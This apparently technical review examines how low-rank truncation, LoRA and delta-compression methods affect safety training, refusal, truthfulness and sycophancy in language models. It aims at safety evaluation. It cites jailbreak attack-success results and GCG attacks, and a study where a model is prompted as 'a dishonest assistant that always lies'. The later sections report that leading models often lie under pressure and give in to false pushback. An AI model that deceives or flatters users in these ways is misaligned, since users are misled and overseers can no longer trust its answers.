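### Why reinforcement learning updates seem to have both full rank and rank 1

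Findings about the rank of reinforcement learning updates seem to conflict. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within a small tolerance. Yet the average rank of the updates was 99.8% of the maximum for Tulu 8B after DPO, 99.4% for DeepSeek Math 7B after reinforcement learning, and above 99% for the two other models they checked.

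Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used reinforcement learning to fully train models to reason, kept only the top singular direction of each update, and still recovered about 99% of the trained models' performance on average.

Both results can be true of the same update. Rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small. An update with one singular value of 10 and 4,095 singular values of 0.01 has full rank, but its top direction holds 99.6% of the energy. Rounding could produce this pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues studied models that store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Rounding each entry separately can erase small changes and also turn a rank-1 update into a full-rank one. Their rank figures therefore neither rule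 out truncation nor support it.

The rank-1 result needs more care, because Cai and colleagues did not simply truncate the update. They enlarged the remaining direction until it was as big as the whole update:

$$\Delta\hat W^{(1)} = \frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F}{\sigma_1}\,\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_1}}\,\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$$

A later paper on the same effect, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), also uses this rescaling. If the top direction holds 4% of the energy, rescaling makes it five times stronger. The operation is closer to LoX, which also strengthens leading directions, than to truncation.

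Cai and colleagues also varied the strength of the rescaled direction. Performance rose quickly, then leveled off, with a peak at about 0.7 times the full update's size. Plain truncation would leave a direction that strong only if it held about half of the update's energy, since $0.7^2 = 0.49$. A weaker direction might still recover much of the gain, but an engineer can't assume it would recover 99%.

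The 99% figure also overstates how much of the reasoning gain the rank-1 model retains. Cai and colleagues describe it as the share of the gain recovered, but they define relative accuracy as the rank-1 model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a rank-1 model that scores 79.2% has a relative accuracy of 99% but retains 96% of the gain.

Despite these reservations, training with LoRA and truncating a full update afterward give the most similar results in reinforcement learning. Rank-1 LoRA can match full fine-tuning there, according to Thinking Machines, and the top direction of a full update, once rescaled, does nearly as well on reasoning tests. Cai and colleagues also tested several of the next directions one at a time and found that each improved reasoning substantially, which suggests some redundancy in the full update.

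The rank-1 result for reinforcement learning may not extend to safety. Cai and colleagues measured only reasoning, and they found that no single direction dominated in supervised fine-tuning or in training on another model's answers. Those updates were 10 to 100 times larger than the reinforcement learning updates and needed more directions to recover their gains. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the safety improvement, so a rank-1 reinforcement learning update would be little evidence about whether the update that taught the model to refuse can be compressed.

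### Safety training with a rank limit

Xue and Mirzasoleiman provide the best evidence that refusal itself needs only a low-rank update. Their rank-1 LoRA, applied only in the MLP blocks, matched the safety of full fine-tuning in reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It also preserved much more of the models' ability in mathematics, science and coding.

An even smaller update gave nearly the same balance of safety and reasoning in the 14B model. It changed only the up projection, one of the three MLP matrices, in 16 of the 48 layers. At rank 1, that is 16 directions in the whole model, with about 300,000 trainable parameters. The full updates were spread over far more directions, with stable ranks of 40 to 100 in most layers.

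Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a mathematical explanation for this difference. They model each task as a matrix that turns inputs into desired outputs. Training begins at $M_{\text{base}}$, which performs an existing skill perfectly, and aims for $M_{\text{safety}}$, which handles harmful requests. The two tasks use input directions at right angles to one another. If $\rho$ is the stable rank of $M_{\text{safety}}$ (which the paper calls its "intrinsic dimension," a different quantity from the number of trainable coordinates), LoRA at rank $r$ must leave a safety loss of at least

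$$C\left(1 - \frac{r}{\rho}\right)$$

where $C$ is the loss from always giving an output of zero. If $\rho$ were 40, rank-1 LoRA would leave at least 97.5% of that loss. Rank-1 LoRA worked in practice, so if the model is roughly right, safety must have a much lower stable rank than the full update.

The extra rank in the full update comes from damage. The safety examples contain a little random variation along the input directions that the existing skill uses, and the correct response to that variation is zero. Full fine-tuning therefore learns to ignore those directions and ends at $M_{\text{safety}}$ alone. Its update is

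$$\Delta W = M_{\text{safety}} - M_{\text{base}}$$

This adds the safety behavior and erases the old skill. LoRA has too few directions to do both, so it spends them on safety.

The same equation shows when truncation would work. If the two tasks also use separate output directions, the singular directions of the update are those of the two matrices together, sorted by size. Truncation keeps the largest, so it produces a safe model with its old skill restored when the safety directions are larger than the ones that erase the skill. When they are smaller, truncation keeps the damage and discards the safety. LoRA at rank 1 can succeed in both cases, so an engineer can't infer from its success which one applies.

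Real fine-tuning doesn't wipe out old skills this thoroughly, and at least one of the model's predictions is questionable. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that LoRA works best when the skill to preserve is complex, like reasoning. As evidence, they report that LoRA balanced safety and usefulness poorly in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. But other researchers have had good results using LoRA on larger chat models.

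### What the directions of LoRA and full updates have in common

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts, using full fine-tuning and rank-8 LoRA. The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, for models trained only on safety data.

| Model | Before | Full SFT | LoRA SFT | Full DPO | LoRA DPO |
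|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% | 0.1% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 56.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 0.1% | 40.0% |

With supervised fine-tuning, LoRA achieved most of the reduction in every model, but with DPO it fell well short of full fine-tuning. So whether eight directions are enough depends on the training method as well as the behavior.

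However, the full fine-tunes were not always better models. Supervised safety training with full fine-tuning cut Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 54.5 to 9.3 and Mistral's from 56.8 to 6.3, while LoRA kept them at 53.5 and 53.4. The researchers found that these fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests, and a model that refuses nearly everything will have a very low attack success rate.

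To explain why LoRA did less damage, Mou and colleagues compared the top eight input directions of each update with those of the starting model's weights. They measured overlap as the largest dot product between a direction from one set and a direction from the other. The dot product is 0 for directions at right angles and has a size of 1 for directions along the same line. In the matrices with the highest overlap, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

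Both overlaps are with the starting model, not between the LoRA update and the full update. An overlap below 0.1 is unremarkable, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

Truncating the full fine-tuning update to rank 8 would produce a different update from the one LoRA found at the same rank. Truncation would keep exactly the eight full fine-tuning directions compared here, which lie partly along directions the starting model already uses heavily. LoRA's eight directions mostly avoid those.

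The two would also differ in size. In most layers, the LoRA updates were larger than the full updates, even though they had only eight directions, and truncation makes the full update smaller still. A truncated update might therefore be too weak to restore refusal even if it pointed in useful directions, which is one reason to test rescaled versions as well.

Mou and colleagues also trained Llama with LoRA at ranks 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. The updates used every available direction at each rank, but the choice of rank only slightly affected safety. An update can evidently spread over more directions than the task requires, so its rank is a poor guide to the rank needed for safety.

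### When ordinary LoRA misses a good low-rank solution

LoRA can also make a task look harder to compress than it is. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SAILS, a method that improves on LoRA without raising its rank. SAILS uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of many features, ideally with one concept per feature. It identifies features that differ between safe and unsafe responses and uses the corresponding directions to initialize LoRA's output matrix $B$. Training then continues as usual.

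They trained three pretrained models on about 11,500 safe conversations from HH-RLHF, mixed with some general instructions. LoRA and SAILS both used rank 16. Each cell gives the results for full fine-tuning, LoRA and SAILS, in that order. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful requests unlike the training data, and responses to them are scored from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). GCG is an automated attack that searches for text to defeat refusals.

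| Model | Safe responses, HH-RLHF | Harmfulness, HEx-PHI | Attack success, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 89.2 / 87.6 / 96.8% | 1.39 / 1.46 / 1.08 | 21.6 / 24.7 / 15.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.2 / 92.4 / 99.6% | 1.24 / 1.54 / 1.01 | 19.7 / 20.3 / 13.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 / 92.0 / 99.2% | 1.16 / 1.27 / 1.03 | 19.2 / 20.9 / 14.0% |

On requests like those in the training data, ordinary LoRA was about as safe as full fine-tuning. It did worse on HEx-PHI in all three models. An engineer who tested only familiar requests would have missed this gap. (The paper cites Xue and Mirzasoleiman as evidence that LoRA consistently falls short on safety, though they found it comparable to full fine-tuning.)

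SAILS beat both methods with the same rank limit as LoRA, so a safer solution existed at rank 16 that ordinary LoRA didn't find. Some of the improvement may reflect a lenient test, however. One example of a successful response answers a drug-smuggling request by asking about the user's favorite superhero, which is harmless but not a good refusal.

When Wang and colleagues varied the rank of SAILS on Gemma-2-2B, the share of safe responses was 86.2% at rank 1, 92.2% at rank 8, 96.8% at rank 16 and 92.4% at rank 32. This seems to contradict Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that rank 1 is enough, but the two studies updated different numbers of matrices. SAILS changed one matrix in each of four layers, so rank 1 gave it four directions in total. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-1 updates changed all three MLP matrices in all 48 layers of the 14B model, for a total of 144 directions. Their models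 had also learned to follow instructions before safety training, while the Gemma models had only been pretrained.

A claim that safety "has rank 1" therefore means little unless we know the number and type of matrices involved. The same is true of the rank used for truncation, which usually applies to every weight matrix. Six directions per matrix can add up to more than a thousand across a large model.

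### Two routes to the same rank

LoRA and truncation solve different problems. For an update $S$ of rank at most $r$, LoRA looks for the one with the lowest training loss, while truncation looks for the one closest to the full update:

$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(S)\le r} L(W_{\text{start}} + S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\operatorname{rank}(S)\le r} \lVert \Delta W - S\rVert_F^2$$

LoRA training uses examples to adjust each direction in the update, so those directions can compensate for the ones it lacks. Truncation removes directions with small singular values without using examples to check whether they matter to refusal. The directions it keeps were also trained to work in combination with the ones it removes.

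On the toxic-comment dataset, Sun and Troitskii compared truncated full fine-tunes with LoRA models trained at ranks 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. The ranks were similar, since their best truncations of the two Qwen models kept about 180 directions in the largest matrices. In all three models they tested, truncation left less of the unwanted shortcut than LoRA did at the same accuracy, although the difference was smaller in larger models. LoRA models sometimes had a small shortcut at rank 16, but only because they had not yet learned the task well.

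One suggested explanation is that LoRA has to fit strong and weak patterns into the same few directions, which leaves no tail of weak patterns to discard. Whatever the reason, two models can have similar ranks and the same accuracy but still behave differently. If this is also true of refusals, a truncated model may handle borderline requests badly even when a LoRA model handles them well.

LoRA's success means that a low-rank safety update probably exists, so a developer who has the safety data can train one directly instead of truncating a larger update. Someone who downloads a finished chat model usually has only the weights. *PHLoRA*'s method suits that situation because it uses no training data or gradients, but without them it can't check which behaviors the truncated update preserves.

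Perin and colleagues' experiment is still better evidence for truncation than any LoRA result, because they truncated full safety updates and then measured refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's models would be a harder test because their full updates have high stable ranks, and the results could be compared with a rank-1 LoRA trained on the same refusals. If these models stayed safe after their full updates were truncated to rank 1, the case for inferring from a LoRA result that a full update can be truncated would be much stronger. If they did not, LoRA training would have produced a low-rank solution that truncating the full update cannot recover.

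## What delta compression does to honesty and skills

Engineers have compressed many finished updates, but they have mainly tested whether the models could still solve mathematics problems and write code. None of the six studies behind the methods in this section tested whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests. The tests closest to safety were a multiple-choice safety exam, a test of following instructions, and TruthfulQA.

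Truncated updates usually keep much of the gain on these three tests and lose more on hard mathematics and coding. Some truncated models do worse at mathematics than the pretrained models they started from. The TruthfulQA results are mildly encouraging for honesty, but they are weak evidence about whether a compressed model would lie under pressure or flatter its user.

### One bit for every entry

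Truncation records a few directions precisely and discards the rest. BitDelta, the method of Liu and colleagues, records something crude about every entry instead. For an update with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, it stores

$$\hat\Delta = \alpha\,\text{Sign}(\Delta W), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} |\Delta W_{ij}|$$

Every entry becomes $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$, depending on its sign, so it takes one bit instead of the usual 16. Here $\alpha$ is the average size of the entries, which minimizes the squared error, $\sum(|\Delta W_{ij}| - \alpha)^2$. For example, entries of 3, −1, 2 and −2 have an average size of 2, so they become 2, −2, 2 and −2.

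One-bit coding produces a full-rank update because a large table of plus and minus signs almost always has full rank. Every direction of the original update therefore still affects the compressed one, though rounding error may outweigh the weak directions. The exception is an update of rank 1, whose sign table also has rank 1 because the sign of a product is the product of the signs.

If an update's entries follow a bell curve centered on zero, one-bit compression has a squared error of about 36% of the update's energy, however that energy is spread over the singular directions. Truncating a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix to rank 128 takes the same storage, but would have to keep about 64% of the energy to match that error. In Perin and colleagues' largest Llama update, the top 100 directions held only about 37%.

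But the one-bit update is also too weak. Its component along the original update is

$$\frac{\langle \Delta W, \hat\Delta\rangle}{E} = \frac{\alpha\sum|\Delta W_{ij}|}{E} = \frac{nm\,\alpha^2}{E} \approx 0.64$$

so it amounts to 64% of the original update plus rounding noise. Liu and colleagues adjust for this kind of error with a short round of distillation. They tune the single scale $\alpha$ in each matrix until the compressed model's output scores match those of the original on 800 short samples of ordinary web text.

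### Retained gains in a Llama 2 chat model

Liu and colleagues compared one-bit coding with truncation on the chat version of Llama 2-7B, measuring the update from the pretrained model. The model is old, but the comparison is still useful because it covers truthfulness and mathematics in the same update. Chat training raised the TruthfulQA score from 38.96 to 45.32, and truncation to rank 16 left it at 42.57. The retained gain is therefore

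$$\frac{42.57 - 38.96}{45.32 - 38.96} = \frac{3.61}{6.36} \approx 57\%$$

The table gives the same calculation for each version.

| Version | TruthfulQA | Retained gain | GSM8K | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 38.96 | 0% | 13.57 | 0% |
| Full chat model | 45.32 | 100% | 22.74 | 100% |
| Rank 16 | 42.57 | 57% | 7.13 | −70% |
| Rank 16, distilled | 42.42 | 54% | 5.05 | −93% |
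| Rank 128 | 43.90 | 78% | 17.82 | 46% |
| Rank 128, distilled | 43.32 | 69% | 11.83 | −19% |
| One bit | 41.10 | 34% | 18.27 | 51% |
| One bit, distilled | 44.95 | 94% | 20.24 | 73% |

(The paper's text describes this comparison as a test on Vicuna-7B, but the scores match its other results for the Llama 2 chat model.)

At both ranks, truncation kept more of the TruthfulQA gain than of the mathematics gain. Before distillation, rank 128 also kept more than twice as much of the TruthfulQA gain as one-bit coding did with the same storage, even though one-bit coding probably has the smaller squared error. This fits the view that the leading directions account for much of chat training's effect on this score. However, the gain is small. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so the sampling error on a score near 45 is about 1.7 points, or more than a quarter of the gain, and a difference between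 54% and 57% is too small to be meaningful.

When the chat-training update was truncated to rank 16, the model solved about half as many GSM8K problems as it did before chat training. A compressed model's behavior therefore need not fall between that of the starting model and the full fine-tune. The same could happen to refusal, so an engineer can't assume that the pretrained model's attack success rate is the worst possible result.

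Distillation helped one-bit coding a lot, even though it changed only one number per matrix. Most of the information behind the TruthfulQA gain must therefore already have been in the signs. Before distillation, one-bit coding retained between −40% and 95% of the TruthfulQA gain on the other models for which Liu and colleagues give a pretrained score. After distillation, it retained at least 82%. The −40% came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which scored 41.63 after one-bit coding, below its pretrained version's 44.82.

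By contrast, distilling the truncated models made them worse at mathematics. At rank 128, GSM8K fell from 17.82 to 11.83, although the score for conversation quality rose slightly, from 5.68 to 5.85 out of 10. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues used distillation to fit every entry of the low-rank matrices, roughly 320 million numbers at rank 128, to about 100,000 tokens of web text. The model could learn to match the original on web text while getting worse at anything the samples didn't cover.

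Web text contains few harmful requests, so using it to repair a truncated safety update by distillation could also weaken refusals while the model appears to improve. An engineer who does this should probably add harmful requests to the data and retest refusals afterward.

### Spending the same storage on more directions

Truncation normally stores each singular vector at 16 bits per number. In *Delta-CoMe*, Ping, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether it is better to store more directions at lower precision. They used WizardMath, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, and kept the compressed update at 1/16 of its original size. The pretrained model scored 11.0 on GSM8K and the full fine-tune scored 55.2. The middle column shows how many directions fit in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

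| Bits per number | Directions kept | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 43.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 512 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 682 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 45.6 |

Lowering the precision adds error to every direction, so the 8.5-point improvement from 16 bits to 3 must come from the extra directions. This is good evidence that the directions ranked below 128 carry mathematical skill. The final method uses 8 bits for the top two directions, 3 bits for the next 32 and 2 bits for as many more as fit, about 1,000 in all. It scored 53.6, keeping 96% of the gain.

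Ping and colleagues also tested chat models on TruthfulQA and on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety exam. The table shows how much of the gain remained after plain truncation to 1/16 of the original size.

| Chat model | TruthfulQA | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 63% | 77% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 97% | 95% |
| OpenChat-3.5 (from Mistral-7B) | 37% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96% | 97% |

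(For the last two models, these figures assume that the paper's column labels for the two tests are swapped. Mistral-7B's score under "SafetyBench" is close to the TruthfulQA score that Liu and colleagues report for it.)

The results vary too much to support a general rule about rank 128. In two models, truncation kept nearly all of the gains on TruthfulQA and SafetyBench. OpenChat also lost little of its SafetyBench gain, but it lost most of its TruthfulQA gain, and its GSM8K score fell to 50.5, just below the pretrained model's 52.2. Someone who checked only SafetyBench would have missed the losses on the other two benchmarks.

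SafetyBench is also a poor substitute for a refusal test because it measures whether a model can answer multiple-choice questions about safety correctly. A model could identify a request as dangerous on the test and still help a user who made the same request in conversation.

Delta-CoMe kept all of the gain or exceeded it on both tests in all four models. On the Llama-2-7B chat model, it scored 47.0 on TruthfulQA, compared with 44.6 for the uncompressed model. Ping and colleagues reported a score of only 41.1 for BitDelta on the same test. That matches BitDelta's score before distillation, so their comparison probably understates how well BitDelta can perform.

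### Keeping a random sample of the entries

In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) present DARE, which throws away most of the entries at random and enlarges the rest. If $p$ is the share to drop, each entry becomes

$$\widehat{\Delta W}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\[2pt] \dfrac{\Delta W_{ij}}{1-p} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At $p = 0.9$, DARE keeps one entry in ten and multiplies it by ten, so the expected output of the matrix stays the same. As with one-bit coding, the update usually still has full rank. DARE could drop 90% of the entries without much loss of performance in mathematics or coding. A 70-billion-parameter mathematics model still worked with 99% of the update's entries removed, but versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters did not.

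Keeping the largest entries usually gave worse results than keeping a random sample, and enlarging the kept entries made the results even worse. When Yu and colleagues dropped the smallest 70% of entries from 7-billion-parameter models and enlarged the rest, the GSM8K score fell from 46.70 to 0.37. The small entries evidently mattered in combination. Strengthening the largest parts of a truncated update therefore doesn't reliably make up for the missing ones.

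The effect of dropping entries depended heavily on which starting model the update was measured from. WizardCoder-Python-13B comes from a version of Code Llama, which comes from Llama 2. Dropping only 10% of the entries in its update from Llama 2 cut its coding score from 63.41 to 0. That update included all of Code Llama's extra training on 500 billion tokens, and its entries were often above 0.01, compared with less than 0.0002 for the update from Code Llama.

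*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) applies DARE to chat models and finds a much larger loss on TruthfulQA than on mathematics. With 97% of the update's entries removed, a 13-billion-parameter mathematics model dropped only from 47.31 to 46.70 on GSM8K. The Llama 2 chat model of the same size dropped from 47 to 36.29 on TruthfulQA, about the score that Liu and colleagues report for the pretrained model. A setting that is safe for a mathematics model can therefore remove the whole TruthfulQA gain from a chat model. The two models have different updates, so the result doesn't prove that truthfulness is more fragile in general.

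The paper's own method, UltraDelta, rounds each entry to one of 16 values, then prunes entries at random and rescales the rest. It prunes less in layers whose entries vary more, and it uses a smaller rescaling factor for updates with a larger sum of singular values. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model, it made the update 80 times smaller and raised the TruthfulQA score from 45.17 to 46.14.

Neither UltraDelta nor Delta-CoMe trains a model to be truthful, so their small improvements over the full chat model are probably noise or a side effect of changing how the model weighs its answers. Small losses on the same test therefore call for equal caution.

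### Why heavily trained updates are harder to compress

Li and colleagues, who developed D-QRELO, found that earlier methods performed much worse on recent models. As the mathematics training set for their Llama model grew from 100 thousand to 14 million examples, the average size of the entries in its update more than quadrupled, and both BitDelta and Delta-CoMe retained less of the gain from fine-tuning.

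Li and colleagues blame the larger absolute error. Doubling every entry in an update also doubles the compression error, so the relative error stays the same. But the pretrained weights don't grow with the update, so the same relative error disturbs them more. The update's entries also became more varied, which makes any compressed version less accurate.

Li and colleagues report average entry sizes of 0.002 to 0.004 in powerful recent models, while most models in earlier compression studies had averages below 0.0008. Perin and colleagues' safety updates came from relatively little training, so three to six directions may be far too few for the safety updates in current models.

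D-QRELO combines the two main approaches. It stores the signs and a scale, as BitDelta does, then applies truncation to whatever error remains:

$$\Delta W \approx \alpha\,\text{Sign}(\Delta W) + R_r, \qquad R = \Delta W - \alpha\,\text{Sign}(\Delta W)$$

where $R_r$ keeps the top $r$ singular directions of $R$. Li and colleagues tested each part alone and in combination on five heavily trained models. Each step in the table uses 1/16 of the original storage, and the loss is the average share of the fine-tuning gain that disappeared.

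| First step | Second step | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | none | 58.7% |
| Truncation | more directions | 35.6% |
| Truncation | signs of the remainder | 9.0% |
| Signs | none | 56.1% |
| Signs | truncation of the remainder | 6.2% |

After truncation, a crude record of the entire tail was worth much more than a precise record of its next few directions. For these skills, the tail as a whole clearly mattered. (The results for signs alone are identical to those listed for BitDelta, so the team probably tested it without distillation.)

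Retention varied widely between behaviors, which the average does not show. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, truncation to 1/8 of the original size retained 86% of the gain on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple, checkable instructions. It retained 80% on a test of knowledge across many subjects and only 30% on a coding test. For the 30-billion-parameter version, the figures were 84%, 70% and 26%. Li and colleagues classify IFEval as "alignment," but it contains no harmful requests and does not measure refusal or honesty.

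Task difficulty seems to explain part of the pattern. In a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, truncation retained 42% of the gain on the MATH problem set but only 11% on the harder AIME competition. Plain refusals may resemble the simple instructions in IFEval, while judgments about borderline requests may resemble the harder problems. That would fit the earlier conjecture about the tail, but this is only an analogy until someone measures how truncation affects both kinds of request.

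Compression again left some models scoring lower than they had before fine-tuning. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's MATH score rose from 64.15 to 92.25 after similar training. Truncation to 1/8 of the original size lowered the score to 53.90, and one-bit coding lowered it to 20.95. With D-QRELO, the score was 91.40.

These studies also compare truncation with LoRA on the same training data. When Li and colleagues trained a LoRA update on the 14 million mathematics examples, it retained 83% of the full fine-tune's gain on GSM8K and 81% on MATH. Truncating the full update to about the same size retained 77% and 53%. Ping and colleagues found a similar gap in mathematics, but in coding the truncated model did better, scoring 26.2 on the HumanEval test compared with 17.6 for the LoRA model.

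### Turning full fine-tunes into adapters

Amazon's work on extracting adapters gives a more favorable picture of truncation. *PHLoRA* splits the truncated update into the two thin matrices that LoRA uses:

$$B = U_r\Sigma_r^{1/2}, \qquad A = \Sigma_r^{1/2}V_r^\top$$

Their product $BA$ is exactly the top-$r$ truncation. A company can then load it into any system that serves LoRA adapters.

The researchers tried this on three sizes of Amazon's Nova model. At rank 32, the truncated updates held only 35% to 44% of the energy, but most scores were close to those of the full fine-tunes and some were higher. The largest loss was Nova Pro's on questions about financial reports. Its share of answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 62.48% to 55.22%, while its accuracy on the same questions fell only from 89.38% to 87.96%. At rank 512, the share of exact matches was 61%.

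These were fairly easy tests of truncation. The prompts didn't tell the models what format to use, and the models scored close to zero on several tasks before fine-tuning, so much of the gain probably came from learning the format. The training sets were also moderately sized.

All of these updates came from supervised fine-tuning. *PHLoRA* leaves preference training and reinforcement learning to future work, though developers often use both for safety. The tool can already convert models trained with these methods, but a company that did this would have no published evidence about what happens to the model's refusals.

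### What TruthfulQA leaves out

A better TruthfulQA score doesn't mean a model is less willing to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. They found that most leading models scored well on truthfulness tests but often lied when pressured to. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

MASK separates honesty from accuracy by first eliciting a model's beliefs, then giving it a reason to contradict them. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK as having more than 1,500 examples. Some prompt the model to invent statistics or spread disinformation, and others give it private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Compression could make a model more willing to do these things without changing its beliefs, and therefore without changing its TruthfulQA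 score.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is another form of dishonesty. A plain TruthfulQA score misses it because the test asks each question only once. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had six uncompressed models judge whether statements were truthful. When the researchers falsely pushed back on the models' answers, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points. The models gave in wrongly in 19.4% of trials and corrected a mistake in only 6.1%.

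Removing weights can change sycophancy considerably. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that pruning a chosen set of weights cut the share of questions on which a model gave in to the user from 57.4% to 37.5%. Pruning random weights of similar size left the rate at 57.4%. The researchers pruned weights from the full model, not from an update, and did so to reduce sycophancy. Still, the result suggests that the effect of compression depends on which weights it changes, and truncation drops directions without regard to sycophancy.

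None of the six delta-compression studies measured lying under pressure or sycophancy. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) has the nearest test, but it studied quantization, which stores every weight of a model with fewer bits. On one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 58.7 at 16 bits, about 56.5 at 4 bits, and between 49.5 and 51.7 at 2 bits.

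The loss was smaller when the model wrote its own answers. GPT-4o judged 60.1% of them truthful at 16 bits and 56.2% to 59.7% at 2 bits. But a model can get a perfect truthfulness score by always answering "I have no comment", and GPT-4o judged only 27% of the 16-bit model's answers informative. The size of the loss therefore depends on how the test defines a truthful answer.

Fu and colleagues also told models to lie, with prompts such as "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies." These prompts often turned correct answers into wrong ones at 16, 4 and 2 bits, so the experiment gives little reason to think that compression caused the wrong answers. Simple classifiers could still separate true statements from false ones using the 4-bit Llama model's activations, with close to 100% accuracy in the upper layers, so the model had kept the relevant knowledge and was following the instruction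 to contradict it.

Ordering a model to lie mainly tests whether it obeys. Fu and colleagues did not test deception in pursuit of a goal, lies of omission, or prompts that gently suggest a false belief, and they list all three as open problems. Their results are also hard to apply to truncated updates. Quantizing a whole model can damage its pretrained knowledge, while truncating an update leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and can damage only what fine-tuning added, including any training against lying or flattery.

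## Whether results on whole weight matrices apply to updates

Few delta-compression studies test safety, so writers on how low rank affects safety often cite studies that factorize all of a model's weights. The two operations look alike because both use the SVD and keep the top directions. Factorizing all the weights also shrinks the model itself, which compressing an update does not do. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) report in *Decomposed Trust* that cutting Llama 2-7B to 8% of its parameters reduced its memory use from 24 to 4.4 gigabytes and more than doubled its speed.

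A direction can be strong in an update but weak in the whole matrix, so we can infer little about an update from results on whole matrices unless we know how the update aligns with the weights it changes.

### An update that one truncation keeps and the other deletes

Suppose a layer has four inputs and four outputs, and fine-tuning changes only the last entry of its weight matrix:

$$W_{\text{start}} = \operatorname{diag}(10,\ 5,\ 1,\ 0.1), \qquad \Delta W = \operatorname{diag}(0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.8)$$

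The fine-tuned matrix is $\operatorname{diag}(10, 5, 1, 0.9)$. Truncating it to rank 3 gives $\operatorname{diag}(10, 5, 1, 0)$, which keeps 99.4% of the energy but deletes the whole update. It also deletes the 0.1 that was in the last entry before fine-tuning, so the result differs from the starting model. Truncating the update alone to rank 1 loses nothing, because the update has only one direction.

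Truncating the fine-tuned matrix can also keep more of the update than truncating the update itself. If fine-tuning had added 0.8 to each of the first three entries, truncating the fine-tuned matrix to rank 3 would keep the whole update, while truncating the update to rank 1 would keep only a third of its energy.

In general, let the columns of $U_k$ be the top $k$ output directions of the fine-tuned matrix. Truncating that matrix gives

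$$U_kU_k^\top(W_{\text{start}} + \Delta W) = U_kU_k^\top W_{\text{start}} + U_kU_k^\top\Delta W$$

so the share of the update's energy that survives is

$$\frac{\lVert U_kU_k^\top\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}$$

How much of an update's energy survives truncation of the whole matrix depends on whether the update writes along the matrix's main output directions, not on the update's own rank. If the update's output directions were random, keeping $k$ directions of a matrix with $n$ rows would preserve about $k/n$ of its energy. Halving the parameters of a square matrix means keeping only a quarter of its directions, because storing each direction takes both a column and a row, so such an update would lose about three quarters of its energy.

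### Where real updates lie

Whether these results apply to updates seems to depend on how the model was trained. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, such as those for correct answers to mathematics problems. They identified the largest entries in a low-rank version of each starting matrix and found that reinforcement learning changed these entries less often than chance would predict. It also barely rotated the main singular directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more.

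Two models trained on preferences, one of them with DPO, showed the same pattern as models trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that truncating whole matrices would tend to delete what DPO adds. However, both started from a finished chat model and were trained mainly to follow instructions, so they provide little evidence about an update that first teaches refusal.

Some of the pattern may come from rounding and from the size of the updates. In 16-bit storage, a small change to a large entry can be rounded away, so the entry looks unchanged. Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding exaggerates the pattern but argue that it isn't the cause. A small update also can't rotate strong directions very far, wherever it lies.

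*GCPO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning updates lie mostly outside the starting model's main directions over a whole training run, but that individual steps sometimes overlap them more, often just before accuracy falls. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) proposes that the part of the update that improves reasoning lies inside those directions. Both could be right, since most of an update's energy could lie outside them while the useful part lies inside.

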